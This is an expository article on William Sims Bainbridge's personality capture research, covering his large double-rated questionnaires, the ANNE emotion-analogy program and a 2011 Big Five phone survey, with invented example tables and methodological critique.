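# William Sims Bainbridge's personality capture research and massive questionnaires

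## Building the questionnaires, 1986 to 2003

William Sims Bainbridge, born in 1940, is an American sociologist who has spent much of his career looking for ways to store individual human personalities in computers. He earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1975 with a dissertation on the social movement behind modern rocketry, and became best known for his sociology of religion. He taught in universities until 1992, when he joined the US National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American research, to run its sociology program. He moved to its computer science directorate in 2000 and stayed at the agency until 2023.

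Bainbridge uses the term "personality capture" for recording a person's beliefs, preferences, feelings, memories and habits in a form that a computer can store. Its counterpart, personality emulation, means making a computer system behave as that person would. His main method has been the questionnaire, on a far larger scale than any ordinary survey. By 2006 his programs held 22,000 statements, words and situations for a single person to rate, each of them twice. Bainbridge hopes this work will lead to a kind of survival after death, possibly even in space. He wrote that a person who answers the questions and beams the data upward becomes "a colonist of the universe" (Bainbridge, 2007). The questionnaires themselves are much more sober, and one can judge them without sharing this hope.

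### Why questionnaires and not brain scans

In a July 2006 lecture, published as *Strategies for Personality Transfer*, Bainbridge (2006) described two ways to move a personality into a machine. The neuro-structural approach maps the connections between a brain's neurons so that engineers can run the same network in a computer or perhaps grow a replacement brain from it. The behavioral approach records a person's observable words, actions, and physiological reactions.

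He chose the second route for practical reasons. Scanning a living brain finely enough may destroy it, and harmless methods such as magnetic resonance imaging may not be sharp enough to trace single connections. He also suspected, "without complete confidence", that brain scanning is all or nothing. It may be impossible to tell what one connection means without modeling all the others at once, in which case a brain map would be of little use until it was finished. A finished map could copy the brain perfectly, but he expected it to take several decades. Neuroscientists would keep working on scanning for their own reasons, so nobody had to choose between the two routes in 2006.

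A behavioral record has some value even when it is incomplete. Bainbridge expected its fidelity to the person to improve gradually. He also thought that capture was well ahead of emulation, and he saw this as good news because one could record people who were likely to die soon and leave the problem of reanimating them to somebody later. Questionnaires record opinions best, which suited his purpose. He argued that people who think of themselves mainly in terms of their values and beliefs will want those to survive.

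The plan to record now and emulate later works only if the answers stored today turn out to be the ones needed for a future emulation. Bainbridge advised starting with a low-fidelity record and adding to it through life as methods improve, which is sensible for the young and healthy. But for the old and ill, whose cases he thought most urgent, the first record may well be the last. The questionnaires are probably so large partly because it was impossible to know which answers would matter, and there might be no later chance to collect more.

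### Correlation, factor analysis and the Big Five

This work uses two statistical tools throughout. The first, correlation, is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings move together. Suppose many people rate two statements, one saying that all nuclear power plants should close and the other that nuclear power should expand. Those who agree with the first will mostly reject the second, so the correlation is negative. A value near zero means knowing one rating hardly helps you guess the other.

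Most opinion researchers compare a pair of items across many people. Bainbridge relied heavily on a different method, in which one person rates every item on two scales and the scales are then compared across the items. He did this because someone answering alone at a computer has no other respondents to be compared with.

Factor analysis begins with the correlations between all pairs of items. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, too many to read through, so the analyst uses the method to reduce them to a few underlying dimensions, or factors. Items whose ratings rise and fall together are grouped under the same factor, and an item's loading measures how strongly it is associated with that factor. The number of factors depends partly on the analyst's choice. A common rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which roughly means every factor that accounts for more of the variation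 than a single item would.

The best-known product of this method is the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. Its dimensions are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and a fifth that psychologists call intellect, imagination or openness to experience. In *Ideal Personalities* (2011), Bainbridge traced the model to Raymond Cattell, who thought in the 1940s that a full description might need sixteen dimensions. Later psychologists failed to replicate some of these, and by the 1990s most had settled on five. Bainbridge used a version by Lewis Goldberg, who wanted psychological scales to be free of copyright. It consists of 100 short phrases, twenty for each dimension. The whole tradition is based on the words people ordinarily use to describe one another, such as "warm", "cold" or "trustworthy", and Bainbridge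 described the result as systematized folk psychology.

Bainbridge thought any personality capture should include the Big Five traits, but that they were not enough. He called the focus on traits that everybody shares the "lowest common denominator fallacy". The psychologists who built the Big Five were looking for dimensions that cut across all human groups, and some of them deliberately excluded differences between men and women. Two people can have the same five scores and still disagree about religion, war and food. He believed that the core of a particular individual also lies in central beliefs and attitudes and in distinctive skills, so he needed thousands of questionnaire items.

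### From textbook disks to the web

Bainbridge's first tools were for students. In 1986 he published *Experiments in Psychology*, a small book with a disk of programs, and he later counted it as his first contribution to personality capture. One program repeated a classic experiment on short-term memory that Saul Sternberg had done at Bell Telephone Laboratories twenty years earlier. Another was a simple video game for two, based on research into how cooperation and hostility arise. By Bainbridge's 2006 account, the program most important to his later work let the user construct a simple questionnaire, administer it and analyze the answers. He wrote a more complex questionnaire program for his 1989 textbook *Survey Research* and added analysis tools for another textbook in 1992.

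This software could put any number of questions to a person, but it did not help Bainbridge think of them. In the mid-1990s he began to explore the World Wide Web as a source of what he called "culturally grounded" questionnaires with thousands of items. His website The Question Factory dates from 1997. Survey 2000, his largest source of material, was someone else's project, an early and very large online survey sponsored by the National Geographic Society and created by a team under the sociologist James Witte. Bainbridge reported in *Validity of Web-Based Surveys* that about 50,000 adults completed it, most of them Americans and Canadians, with at least 100 from each of thirty-three other nations. The survey mainly covered migration, regional culture and community life. Bainbridge added an open-ended question about the future a century from then.

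About 20,000 people did so. From their answers he took 2,000 distinct predictions, which became the items in a program called The Year 2100. It was the model for a series of such programs, which he called modules.

### How The Year 2100 works

The respondent rates every prediction on two scales, one for how good it would be if it came true and one for how likely it is to come true. This double rating is the central device of Bainbridge's questionnaires. The example below, in which the predictions, people and numbers are invented, shows what it adds. Anna and Ben use scales from 1 to 8 and agree completely about what would be good.

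| Prediction | Good (Anna and Ben) | Likely (Anna) | Likely (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors can cure most cancers | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Nations no longer go to war | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| People live permanently on Mars | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Most people share one language | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| The sea covers many coastal cities | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Governments track every citizen | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The first scale alone does not distinguish Anna from Ben. One way to measure optimism is to correlate the scales. A high positive correlation means that the person expects what he or she wants. The correlation is −0.51 for Anna and +0.87 for Ben. The table also shows what Bainbridge called the individual's "utopia", the great things that the person thinks are unlikely to happen. Anna's utopia is a world without war and, less strongly, settlers on Mars. Ben expects peace, so his utopia includes only the settlers on Mars.

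The real module covers twenty areas of life, with an average of 100 predictions for each, and measures optimism separately in every area. A single overall score would hide the fact that someone may be hopeful about medicine but gloomy about government. Correlating the scales also helps with respondents who give high ratings to nearly everything, a habit that Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston described in 1960 and that Bainbridge took up again in an article for the Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness (2023). If the habit adds about the same amount to every rating, it doesn't change the correlation.

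Bainbridge imagined a center where people would spend several days having their personalities recorded through physical tests, video of their movements, and questionnaires to fill the pauses. The Year 2100 module was one of his two first choices for these questionnaires. He explained that its items measure many beliefs and values and also prompt respondents to think about the future they hope to experience.

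### Eleven modules, 44,000 ratings

By 2006 Bainbridge had ten more modules of the same design, and he had released all eleven except Self II, which was still in testing.

| Module | What the respondent rates | Items | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Year 2100 | Predictions of the future | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Beliefs | Agree-or-disagree statements | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Beliefs II | Agree-or-disagree statements | 2,000 | 4,000 |
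| Wisdom | Agree-or-disagree statements | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Emotions | Situations that might arouse one of twenty common emotions | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Experience | Experiences a person may have | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Taste | Foods | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Association | Connections between pairs of words | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Action | Various actions | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Self | Adjectives describing oneself | 1,600 | 3,200 |
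| Self II | Public-domain equivalents of standard psychological measures | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 22,000 | 44,000 |

Nine modules of 2,000 items each make 18,000, and Action and Self bring the total to 22,000. At five seconds a rating, The Year 2100 would take about five and a half hours and the whole set about sixty-one, or a week and a half of full-time work. Two other programs were separate from the series. One was an experimental test of short-term memory, updated from the 1986 disk, and the other was ANNE, an unfinished program about emotional reactions to events.

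The two scales differ from module to module. In Self and Self II, respondents rate how good each descriptor is and then how well it describes them. The ratings record both their values and their self-image, and Bainbridge derived a measure of self-esteem from the pair. These modules are also the most prone to social desirability bias, the tendency of people to describe themselves in ways that make a good impression. Bainbridge acknowledged that some people are also poorly prepared to put their view of themselves into words. Predictions about the year 2100 are less prone to social desirability bias because they don't make respondents look better or worse.

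The project's main journal publication from these years is "Massive Questionnaires for Personality Capture", which appeared in *Social Science Computer Review* in 2003. In the 2006 lecture, Bainbridge cited it and a 2004 book chapter on cultural and individual conceptions of the Internet's future for the web methods of the 1990s. Twenty years after the article appeared, he still cited it on how to collect definitive data from a conscious mind, which he regarded as the first challenge of personality emulation. The journal also published an article on video-game glitches and cheats by Wilma Alice Bainbridge and William Sims Bainbridge, which he connected with the idea that games could record habits of behavior.

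At least one writer outside Bainbridge's circle drew on the 2003 article. In *Survival as a Digital Ghost* (2007), the philosopher Eric Steinhart imagined programs that would imitate a dead person from a lifelong record, and he cited Bainbridge for the questionnaires that would help tune them. Steinhart called the few existing tools "primitive and not widely used".

### What the public's own words supply, and what they miss

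Many of the items in Bainbridge's modules are of a kind that researchers have tested on large and often random samples. He listed professional surveys that could have filled the modules entirely, including the General Social Survey, a long-running sociological questionnaire, and the American National Election Studies. But national surveys are expensive, which keeps them short. In *Validity of Web-Based Surveys*, Bainbridge argued that research on culture, ideology and personality may need a very large number of variables, some of which mean something only to small groups. He had met this problem before in studies of spaceflight and science fiction enthusiasts, where he gave people more than 100 items on subjects that most citizens never think about. Open questions let respondents raise such concerns, so the researcher doesn't have to guess at them.

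A drawback of these questionnaires is that the people who answer them are volunteers. Bainbridge's best evidence on how volunteers differ comes from the youngest respondents to Survey 2000, aged thirteen to fifteen. He compared 1,191 who answered at home, mostly drawn by National Geographic's magazines and website, with 1,191 who answered at school, many of them as a class assignment. The home group was clearly more interested in archaeology, astronomy, history and reading, and the school group in football, fishing and skateboarding. Across 95 items, the percentages of "yes" answers in the two groups correlated at 0.83. He also calculated how strongly each answer was associated with being a girl, and those figures agreed more closely between the groups, at 0.92. He concluded that a skewed sample distorts patterns of association less than it distorts simple percentages.

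For The Year 2100, the skew in percentages matters even less, because each distinct prediction enters the pool only once, no matter how many people thought of it. Omission is a more serious risk, because a fear or hope that occurred only to people offline could not become an item, and in late 1998 home computers with Internet access were still much more common in affluent households. Bainbridge also shaped the pool by deciding which predictions counted as distinct, and another reader of the same 20,000 answers would have ended up with a somewhat different 2,000.

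The teenagers' answers also point to a problem that a bigger pool of statements makes worse, because people answer less coherently about things they have never considered. The two opposed statements about nuclear power correlated at −0.52 in the home group but only −0.18 in the school group. Two opposed statements about the environment correlated at −0.16 at home and +0.06 at school, perhaps because the school pupils reacted to little more than the word "environment". Anyone who completes The Year 2100 is rating the preoccupations of thousands of strangers, so an unknown share of the 4,000 ratings will be noise of this kind. Answering the questionnaire a second time would help to show how much.

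A questionnaire given to everyone misses some parts of a person. Bainbridge, a certified piano tuner, thought that this skill reflected something important about him, including a special way of hearing, but he saw no sense in testing everybody on it. He also pointed out that people are often unaware of habits such as twirling their hair or always walking home by the same street, so they are unlikely to mention them in answer to an open question or recognize them in a list.

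Predictions also go out of date. The items in The Year 2100 record what Internet users of the late 1990s thought might happen, and a respondent today has hopes and worries that few of those users could have expressed. In 2023 Bainbridge was still developing questionnaires in which people rate predictions as good or bad and likely or unlikely. His article on astronaut intelligence in the Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness (2026) has a section headed "Creating New Questionnaires".

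## Detailed studies of a single person, 2001 to 2006

Bainbridge used himself to test whether a person could finish a set of questionnaires that asks for 44,000 ratings. In the essay *Progress toward Cyberimmortality* (2004), he reported that he had recorded his own answers to about 100,000 questions, and that other people had helped with the experiments too. At five seconds an answer, 100,000 questions take about 139 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. The task is therefore feasible for at least one person, but Bainbridge had written the software and found answering questions fun.

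Other researchers expect less patience from participants. Revelle, Condon and colleagues, for instance, review a method of collecting personality data that deliberately gives each participant only some of the questions. Bainbridge agreed that most people would need a motive to answer so many questions, so he wanted later systems to do something useful for users while recording them, such as giving advice or psychotherapy. He attempted this with a program called ANNE (Analogies in Natural Emotion), which also gave him a detailed study of a single respondent.

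### Why study one person

Psychologists call research on a single person idiographic, as opposed to nomothetic research, which looks for generalizations about all or most people. Idiographic work was common in the mid-twentieth century, when psychoanalysis was at its height, and Bainbridge associated it especially with the psychologist Henry Murray. He complained that biographers and novelists had since taken over almost all study of individuals, and he hoped that cognitive science would bring it back into the sciences.

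Personality capture requires detailed studies of individuals because a pattern across many people may not hold within any one of them. If easily frightened people tend to be hard to excite, a survey would find a negative correlation between fear and excitement. But a particular climber may still feel most excited when most afraid, and a program that imitates the climber must reproduce this. A researcher would have to ask the climber about a great many situations to discover it. Bainbridge suspected that conventional research had overlooked important differences between people because it never had enough data about any one of them.

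### How ANNE finds an analogy

ANNE started with 2,000 situations. Half came from two questionnaires that Bainbridge posted on the web through The Question Factory. Each named ten emotions and asked people what made them feel each one, and what might make someone very different from them feel it. Hundreds of people answered, and he edited their replies into 1,000 situations. For the other 1,000, he ran twenty web searches and wrote short descriptions based on the literary works and essays he found. Eight of the twenty emotions were pleasant (joy, love, pride, gratitude, satisfaction, pleasure, desire and lust) and eight were unpleasant (fear, anger, hate, disgust, shame, sadness, pain and frustration). The other four were excitement, surprise, boredom and indifference.

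One research subject, whom Bainbridge did not name, then carried a pocket computer for months and rated the situations at convenient moments. Each situation got 23 ratings, 20 for the emotions and three for how good, how active and how strong it seemed. The last three scales come from the semantic differential, a method the psychologist Charles Osgood developed to measure emotional meaning. The same person had already rated every situation for how good it was and how well it would arouse the emotion Bainbridge had linked it to. The total was 25 ratings for each of 2,000 situations, or 50,000 data points.

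With these ratings in memory, the program could serve as a personal adviser. Bainbridge's example was someone about to give a speech, who enters "lecturing to a critical audience" and rates this situation from 1 to 8 on all 23 scales, perhaps giving it 5 for anger, 2 for boredom and 7 for shame. When the user presses a button marked "Get Analogies", the program lists the stored situations that the user rated most similarly. The program also adds the new situation to the database, where it can appear as an analogy later.

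The first research subject's list had 21 situations, including going to a dentist, being screamed at, losing all one's possessions, being unable to control a vehicle, riding a roller coaster, thunder and galloping horses. Bainbridge saw a common theme of helplessness, of being overpowered or out of one's depth, and suggested that this was what lecturing to a critical audience meant to this person. The program did not interpret the list. The user was supposed to look for the theme and perhaps remember what had worked in similar situations.

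Bainbridge's reading is plausible for the dentist and the runaway vehicle. It is less convincing for thunder and galloping horses, which may be on the list only because they are startling. People who look for a theme in 21 items will usually find one. Bainbridge did not report a fairer test, which would mix the program's choices with randomly picked situations and ask the respondent which felt most like lecturing.

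He also did not give the formula that ANNE used to measure similarity. One simple method is to add up the differences between ratings. The following invented example uses only four scales, and the new situation is taking a driving test.

| Situation | Fear | Shame | Joy | Excitement | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a driving test (new) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | |
| Visiting a dentist | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
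| Riding a roller coaster | 6 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Forgetting a friend's birthday | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Winning a race | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The dentist is the closest match, but another formula could give a different list. Adding up differences accounts for how strong the feelings are, whereas a program that correlated the ratings could match the driving test with something only mildly unpleasant, if the same feelings were relatively high and low in both.

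### Three factors and a two-year gap

Bainbridge used factor analysis to find out how the twenty emotions were related for this respondent. Each of the 190 correlations between emotions is based on 2,000 pairs of ratings. He kept the three factors with eigenvalues above 1. The unpleasant factor has its strongest loadings on frustration and shame (both 0.80) and sadness (0.78). The pleasant factor has its strongest on lust (0.81), love (0.80) and desire (0.79). The remaining factor, which Bainbridge described as energetic, has excitement and surprise at one end and boredom and indifference at the other.

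The pleasant and unpleasant factors are not exact opposites. Joy, satisfaction and pride load positively on the pleasant factor and negatively on the unpleasant one, but lust has almost no connection with the unpleasant factor. For this person, it seems that satisfaction, unlike lust, was partly the absence of feelings like frustration and shame, a detail that five trait scores would not capture.

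Based on the sum of their squared loadings, the three factors account for about 63 percent of the variation in the twenty emotion scales. So the 40,000 emotion ratings contain a lot of repetition, and fewer scales would have captured the same broad pattern. The remaining 37 percent is a mix of finer distinctions in this person's feelings and careless or arbitrary ratings, which only a second round of emotion ratings could separate.

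The respondent repeated one scale, giving good–bad ratings in 2001 and again in 2003, the second time in the same months as the emotion ratings. (Bainbridge put the gap at one year in one passage and two in another, but the dates on his results support two.) The correlation between "joy" and "good" was 0.60 with the 2001 ratings and 0.76 with the 2003 ratings. For "satisfaction" it rose from 0.59 to 0.77. All sixteen of the clearly pleasant or unpleasant emotions correlated more strongly with the later good–bad ratings, by about 0.11 on average.

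Bainbridge concluded that the respondent's view of which situations were good had changed over the two years. The two figures compare the same set of joy ratings with older and newer judgments of what is good, so they do not show that joy had become more important to the respondent. Bainbridge warned against this kind of misreading.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 2,000 situations the margin of error on each correlation is at most about 0.03. But the explanation could be more mundane than a change of values. Someone who rates thunder for joy and for goodness in the same few months probably has a similar storm in mind both times, and may also try to be consistent. Two years earlier, the word may have brought a different storm to mind. The obvious check is to correlate the two sets of good–bad ratings with each other, but Bainbridge did not report that correlation with these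 results. The joy correlations alone are compatible with almost any value for it from zero to 0.98.

Either explanation is awkward for an archive. If the person's values really changed, a record made in 2001 was out of date by 2003. If they didn't, individual ratings are noisier than the size of the database suggests.

A large number of situations gives precise figures for one person but doesn't show how unusual that person is. This respondent, for example, hardly distinguished between "active" and "strong", which correlated with excitement at 0.45 and 0.48. Studies that ask many people a few questions usually find these scales clearly distinct. The result may reflect a real peculiarity of this person or Bainbridge's unusual method, and only having other people rate the same 2,000 situations could settle which. The three factors need the same comparison. Bainbridge had collected the situations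 to arouse particular emotions, most of them plainly pleasant or unpleasant, so the division between pleasant and unpleasant would probably be prominent in almost anybody's ratings. He suggested that a commercial version of ANNE should hold the responses of 100 or more people as a baseline.

By 2006 Bainbridge was planning a larger version, which he described in his lecture that July. The system would have 4,000 built-in situations, and the user would add 1,000 personal memories, each a paragraph long. Rating all 5,000 on the twenty emotions would take 100,000 ratings. He listed the program as still under development. The built-in situations came from strangers and so left out the user's own experiences, which the memories would add. Bainbridge also preferred these memories to devices that record everything a person sees and hears. He thought such recording projects were in a sense too ambitious,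 because people remember only a small part of what the machines record.

### Self-esteem as a correlation

Bainbridge (2006) also used correlations within one person to measure self-esteem. In Self and Self II, a person gives each descriptor two ratings, "good" and "like me", and Bainbridge correlated these across items. A high correlation means that the person sees in themselves the qualities they admire. Here are eight ratings by an invented respondent, Carla.

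| Descriptor | Area | Good | Like me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever | Intellect | 8 | 7 |
| Curious | Intellect | 7 | 8 |
| Forgetful | Intellect | 2 | 3 |
| Gullible | Intellect | 1 | 1 |
| Strong | Body | 7 | 3 |
| Graceful | Body | 6 | 2 |
| Clumsy | Body | 2 | 6 |
| Sickly | Body | 1 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.96 for the four descriptors of intellect and −0.87 for the four about the body. The correlation for all eight together is 0.38, which obscures the contrast. Bainbridge considered it a key result that individuals have several kinds of self-esteem. He said it was quite common for intellect and physical characteristics to diverge in this way, but gave no figures.

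The measure has the advantage of being based on people's own standards. Someone who admires quietness and is quiet scores well, whatever others think of quiet people. One weakness is that a correlation ignores the size of the differences, so people who see slightly more good than bad in themselves can score as high as people who see only good.

This measure of one person's self-esteem can also be confused with a correlation across many people. *Consciousness and Culture* (Bainbridge 2023) describes a later phone survey in which 5,081 Americans rated how good it is to have a rich vocabulary and how well this described them. The two ratings correlated at 0.64, so people who valued a rich vocabulary more also tended to say they had one. This correlation does not measure any individual's self-esteem.

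Social desirability bias is a more serious problem than the habit of giving everything a high rating. That habit largely cancels out, but claiming good qualities and denying bad ones raises the correlation. Personality psychologists have met the same problem on a larger scale. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) criticizes research that found a single "Big Trait" behind all desirable traits, because the underlying model did not control for rating biases.

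How much this matters depends on what the record is for. *Personality Data*, part of a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, points out that some self-reports are true by definition. If you think you have high self-esteem, you have it. A sincere but flattering self-portrait is therefore an accurate record of the person's self-image, which an emulation ought to reproduce when it talks about itself, but it is a poor guide to how the person behaves. A deliberately false self-portrait is no use for either purpose.

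Bainbridge knew of several ways around the problem. One was to have people who know the individual well fill in the Big Five questionnaire, which Bainbridge (2006) thought might be more objective. Another was a 1954 test in which Manford Kuhn and Thomas McPartland asked people to answer the question "Who am I?" twenty times. The scorer counted how many answers named social groups and how many named individual characteristics, a distinction that respondents probably did not expect. Bainbridge was most impressed by Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji's Implicit Association Test, which presents quick choices between two stimuli and times the answers to detect attitudes that people do not report or may not know they have. However, his own list of thirteen programs included no test of this kind.

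### Eight principles for capturing a personality

Toward the end of the 2006 lecture, Bainbridge set out eight principles for designing a system of personality capture:

1. Look for overlaps between different aspects of personality, so that one measure can serve several purposes.
2. Separate the core of a personality from its periphery.
3. Begin with a low-fidelity record and improve it gradually.
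4. Concentrate on what a definite goal requires, such as preserving a professional's expertise or a dancer's movements.
5. Capture personality as a by-product of doing something else.
6. Give priority to whatever the person regards as his or her self.
7. Capture one aspect, emulate it, evaluate the emulation and use the results to refine the capture.
8. Compare costs with benefits.

Gradual fidelity was the most practical of these. Bainbridge imagined a recording session of several days that would cover only "the core of the core". Its questionnaires would be The Year 2100 and the first 500 items of Self II, which together require 5,000 ratings and take about seven hours. The person could do the rest later at home.

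Bainbridge proposed an organization to run this, the Center for Personality Transfer, which might be a company, a professional service or a cooperative. Members would e-mail their answers and get personal analyses back, partly to keep them interested. Perhaps once a month they would receive a new psychological test resembling a simple video game, and once a year they would return for a check-up. The Center would keep several secure copies of every archive.

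Bainbridge (2006) wrote, "What you think you are determines what you want to immortalize," so the right contents for an archive differ from person to person. Questionnaires suit people who identify with their values and beliefs. People who identify with their deeds would want a robot or software agent to continue their work. Those who mainly hope to be remembered might record episodes from their lives and advice for their descendants. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it makes fidelity harder to judge. A man may regard his political opinions as his essence while his family would chiefly miss his jokes, so an archive that satisfied him could disappoint them.

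Bainbridge also hoped that personality capture would improve people, for example by guiding them to experiences that strengthen weak sides of their character. This goal is in tension with accuracy, because the more the process changes someone, the sooner their early answers go out of date.

The loop of capture, emulation and evaluation is the most important principle for testing whether the method works. Bainbridge (2006) admitted that it might look very costly, but argued that it builds verification into the process. A simple prediction program would be enough for the emulation. With the ANNE data, a researcher could hide 200 of the 2,000 situations, have a program predict the respondent's feelings about them from the other 1,800, and compare the predictions with the real ratings. Large errors would show where to ask more questions. The researcher could also measure how accuracy changed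 as the number of ratings grew, and so estimate what Bainbridge called the point of diminishing returns. In the 2006 lecture, Bainbridge was still only recommending the loop.

### Acceptable fidelity at a middle-class price

Bainbridge nevertheless believed that a combination of methods could already capture "core personality at an acceptable level of fidelity", at a cost middle-class people in advanced societies could readily afford. This cost is believable for the questionnaires, because software is cheap to copy and respondents work for free. He even thought this effort was ethically good, since it meant the rich would have no great advantage. The Center would cost more, with its technicians, special equipment and annual visits, and he gave no price for it.

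The word "acceptable" is much harder to defend. In 2004 Bainbridge described the behavioral methods as ready to make "at least low fidelity copies", and shortly afterwards he called their fidelity moderate. In 2006 he said that a complete behavioral record was beyond current technology. None of these terms refers to a measurement. The 2004 essay also seems to undercut the later claim. Bainbridge wrote there that once we can duplicate a mind in a computer, we will know far better how much information we need and of what kinds, but "We do not currently have this knowledge." Without it, nobody could say that a record was good enough for emulation, though a file of rated opinions would be good enough for grandchildren who want to know what someone believed.

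The word "core" is also a problem because Bainbridge's own principles include distinctive skills and strategies of adaptation in the core of an individual, and his methods were weakest at capturing these. His craft of piano tuning, for instance, involves manual dexterity and a system for working through more than 200 strings. An engineer could interview the tuner about every detail, but Bainbridge considered this too labor-intensive and called for a more automated method. He also pointed out that skill is hard to distinguish from intention. For example, to know whether an offensive man has bad manners, you need to know whether he meant to offend.

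Research on measuring habits was no further along. Bainbridge thought that researchers might have to begin by reviewing the scattered literature and then run pilot studies to develop measures. He considered psychoanalytic interviews an inefficient and rather subjective way to study the unconscious patterns in how people treat one another. Questionnaires could cover particular strategies, such as guile and deceit, but for a more objective record he imagined video games that would put players in difficult situations and store what they did.

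## The phone survey and the 2014 book

The ANNE ratings came from a single person, but in 2011 Bainbridge collected answers from thousands of people by making the questionnaire much shorter. He already had a desktop program, evidently Self II, that included Lewis Goldberg's 100 Big Five phrases among its 2,000 items. Michael Clancy of the Terasem Movement, an organization that works toward preserving human minds in digital form, adapted it into an Android app that used only those 100 phrases. Terasem's leader, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, supported the project.

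Users rated each phrase, such as "make friends easily", from 1 to 8 twice, first for how good it is to be like this and then for how well it described them. At five seconds each, the 200 ratings take about seventeen minutes. Bainbridge reported that 3,267 residents of the fifty US states responded in the first few days. The total eventually reached 5,081, and coordinates from the phone network confirmed each person's location.

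### Genius and sympathy

In *Ideal Personalities*, Bainbridge analyzed only the "good" ratings. He wanted to know how future-oriented people imagine the ideal human being, since this might help people decide which human abilities to enhance. The average rating across all 100 phrases was about 5.1. He selected the 25 best-rated phrases, nearly all more than a standard deviation (0.73) above that average, and used factor analysis to see which ones had correlated ratings.

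| Factor | Phrases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Genius | 11 | Am quick to understand things; have excellent ideas; pay attention to details |
| Social Sympathy | 9 | Sympathize with others' feelings; love children; show my gratitude |
| Social Orientation | 3 | Make people feel at ease; am interested in people |
| Social Skills | 2 | Am skilled in handling social situations; make friends easily |

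People who score high on the Genius factor value these qualities more than other respondents do, but they are not necessarily geniuses. Bainbridge saw the two small factors as offshoots of Social Sympathy and gave them only provisional names.

Because the two main factors separated clearly, he concluded that people differ greatly in how they rate the two sets of phrases. The separation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because he used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated and would have produced independent dimensions even if people who admired genius also tended to admire sympathy. The factors also largely follow the way Goldberg built his list. Most of the Genius phrases come from his imagination dimension and the Social Sympathy phrases from agreeableness, while both Social Skills phrases come from extraversion. The analysis mainly shows that these groupings still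 appear when people rate what is good in a person instead of describing themselves.

### Five dimensions or fifteen

For his 2023 article, Bainbridge reanalyzed the data using all 100 phrases and all 5,081 people. The program produced essentially the Big Five when he set it to find five dimensions, and fifteen factors when he kept every one with an eigenvalue above 1. Of those fifteen, extraversion had survived best. He still thought the Big Five were too coarse to describe an individual, but useful for communicating with the general public.

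The fifteen dimensions are not necessarily the same as Cattell's sixteen, though the numbers are close. The eigenvalue rule also tends to keep too many factors when a questionnaire is long. With 100 items and 5,081 people, even random answers would give many eigenvalues slightly above 1, the largest about 1.3. Some of the fifteen may also be little more than pairs of near-synonyms, such as "am quick to understand things" and "catch on to things quickly". The extra dimensions matter for personality capture if they help predict something about a person that the first five do not. The app collected no other data about its users that could test this.

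### Values, self-descriptions and the habit of agreeing

Bainbridge also published the two ratings side by side for ten of the phrases. The last column shows how closely the ratings correlated across the 5,081 people.

| Phrase | Average "good" | Average "self" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a rich vocabulary | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.64 |
| Am skilled in handling social situations | 5.9 | 5.8 | 0.63 |
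| Make friends easily | 5.9 | 5.8 | 0.60 |
| Sympathize with others' feelings | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.56 |
| Love order and regularity | 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.54 |
| Am interested in people | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| Try to avoid complex people | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.28 |
| Have frequent mood swings | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Worry about things | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.19 |
| Find it difficult to get down to work | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.13 |

People who valued one of the six attractive qualities more tended to claim more of it. This connection is much weaker for the four less attractive qualities, so people's opinion of a fault is a poor predictor of whether they admit to having it. Respondents were also quite willing to say that they worried, and rated themselves almost a full point higher on worrying than they thought good. The weak connection for faults supports the double rating, because the second answer adds most where it is hardest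 to predict from the first.

Some of these correlations are probably too high because of agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to any statement. It pushes all correlations upward, so similar statements appear more closely related and opposed ones less opposed. The data fit this pattern. Self-ratings for the two extraversion phrases correlated at 0.50, and those for worrying and mood swings at 0.31. Loving order and finding it hard to get down to work belong to opposite ends of conscientiousness, so one might expect a negative correlation of similar size, but the self-ratings correlated at only −0.13 and the "good" ratings at −0.01. The correlation of 0.13 at the bottom of the table may therefore be mostly due to agreement bias.

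Bainbridge had other explanations. Difficulty in getting down to work is a mild, narrow failing and is not the exact opposite of loving order. Some respondents may respect both orderly and disorderly people.

Bainbridge regarded response biases as potentially useful information about the respondent. Couch and Keniston had suggested that "yeasayers" and "naysayers" differ in personality, and he thought they might today be a subset of optimists and pessimists. Using response biases this way is reasonable for personality capture if the habit extends beyond questionnaires. A person who agrees with most statements on a screen may also agree with most things friends say, and an emulation should then do the same. But if the habit appears only on forms, an emulation that copied it would be too agreeable in conversation.

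Goldberg's list makes it possible to measure yeasaying separately. The conscientiousness dimension has eleven positive phrases and nine negative ones, and it is commonly scored by putting a minus sign before the negative ratings and averaging all twenty. A yeasayer who adds one point to every rating raises this score by only a tenth of a point, because the additions nearly cancel out. Without the minus signs, the average rises by a full point. The 25 phrases in *Ideal Personalities* are all favorable, so they don't allow this check, and a yeasayer looks like someone who greatly admires both genius and sympathy.

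### Who answered, and what they could report

The respondents were among the first people to download phone apps, and Bainbridge was not surprised that they valued quick understanding above everything else. He thought a sample of early adopters might be an advantage for a study of ideals, because he expected their ideals to be more visionary than average. By 2023 he suspected that the respondents represented an online transhumanist culture, whose members hope to improve human beings through technology. This is a disadvantage for a baseline, because someone could seem ordinary compared with the respondents but be unusual among the people around them.

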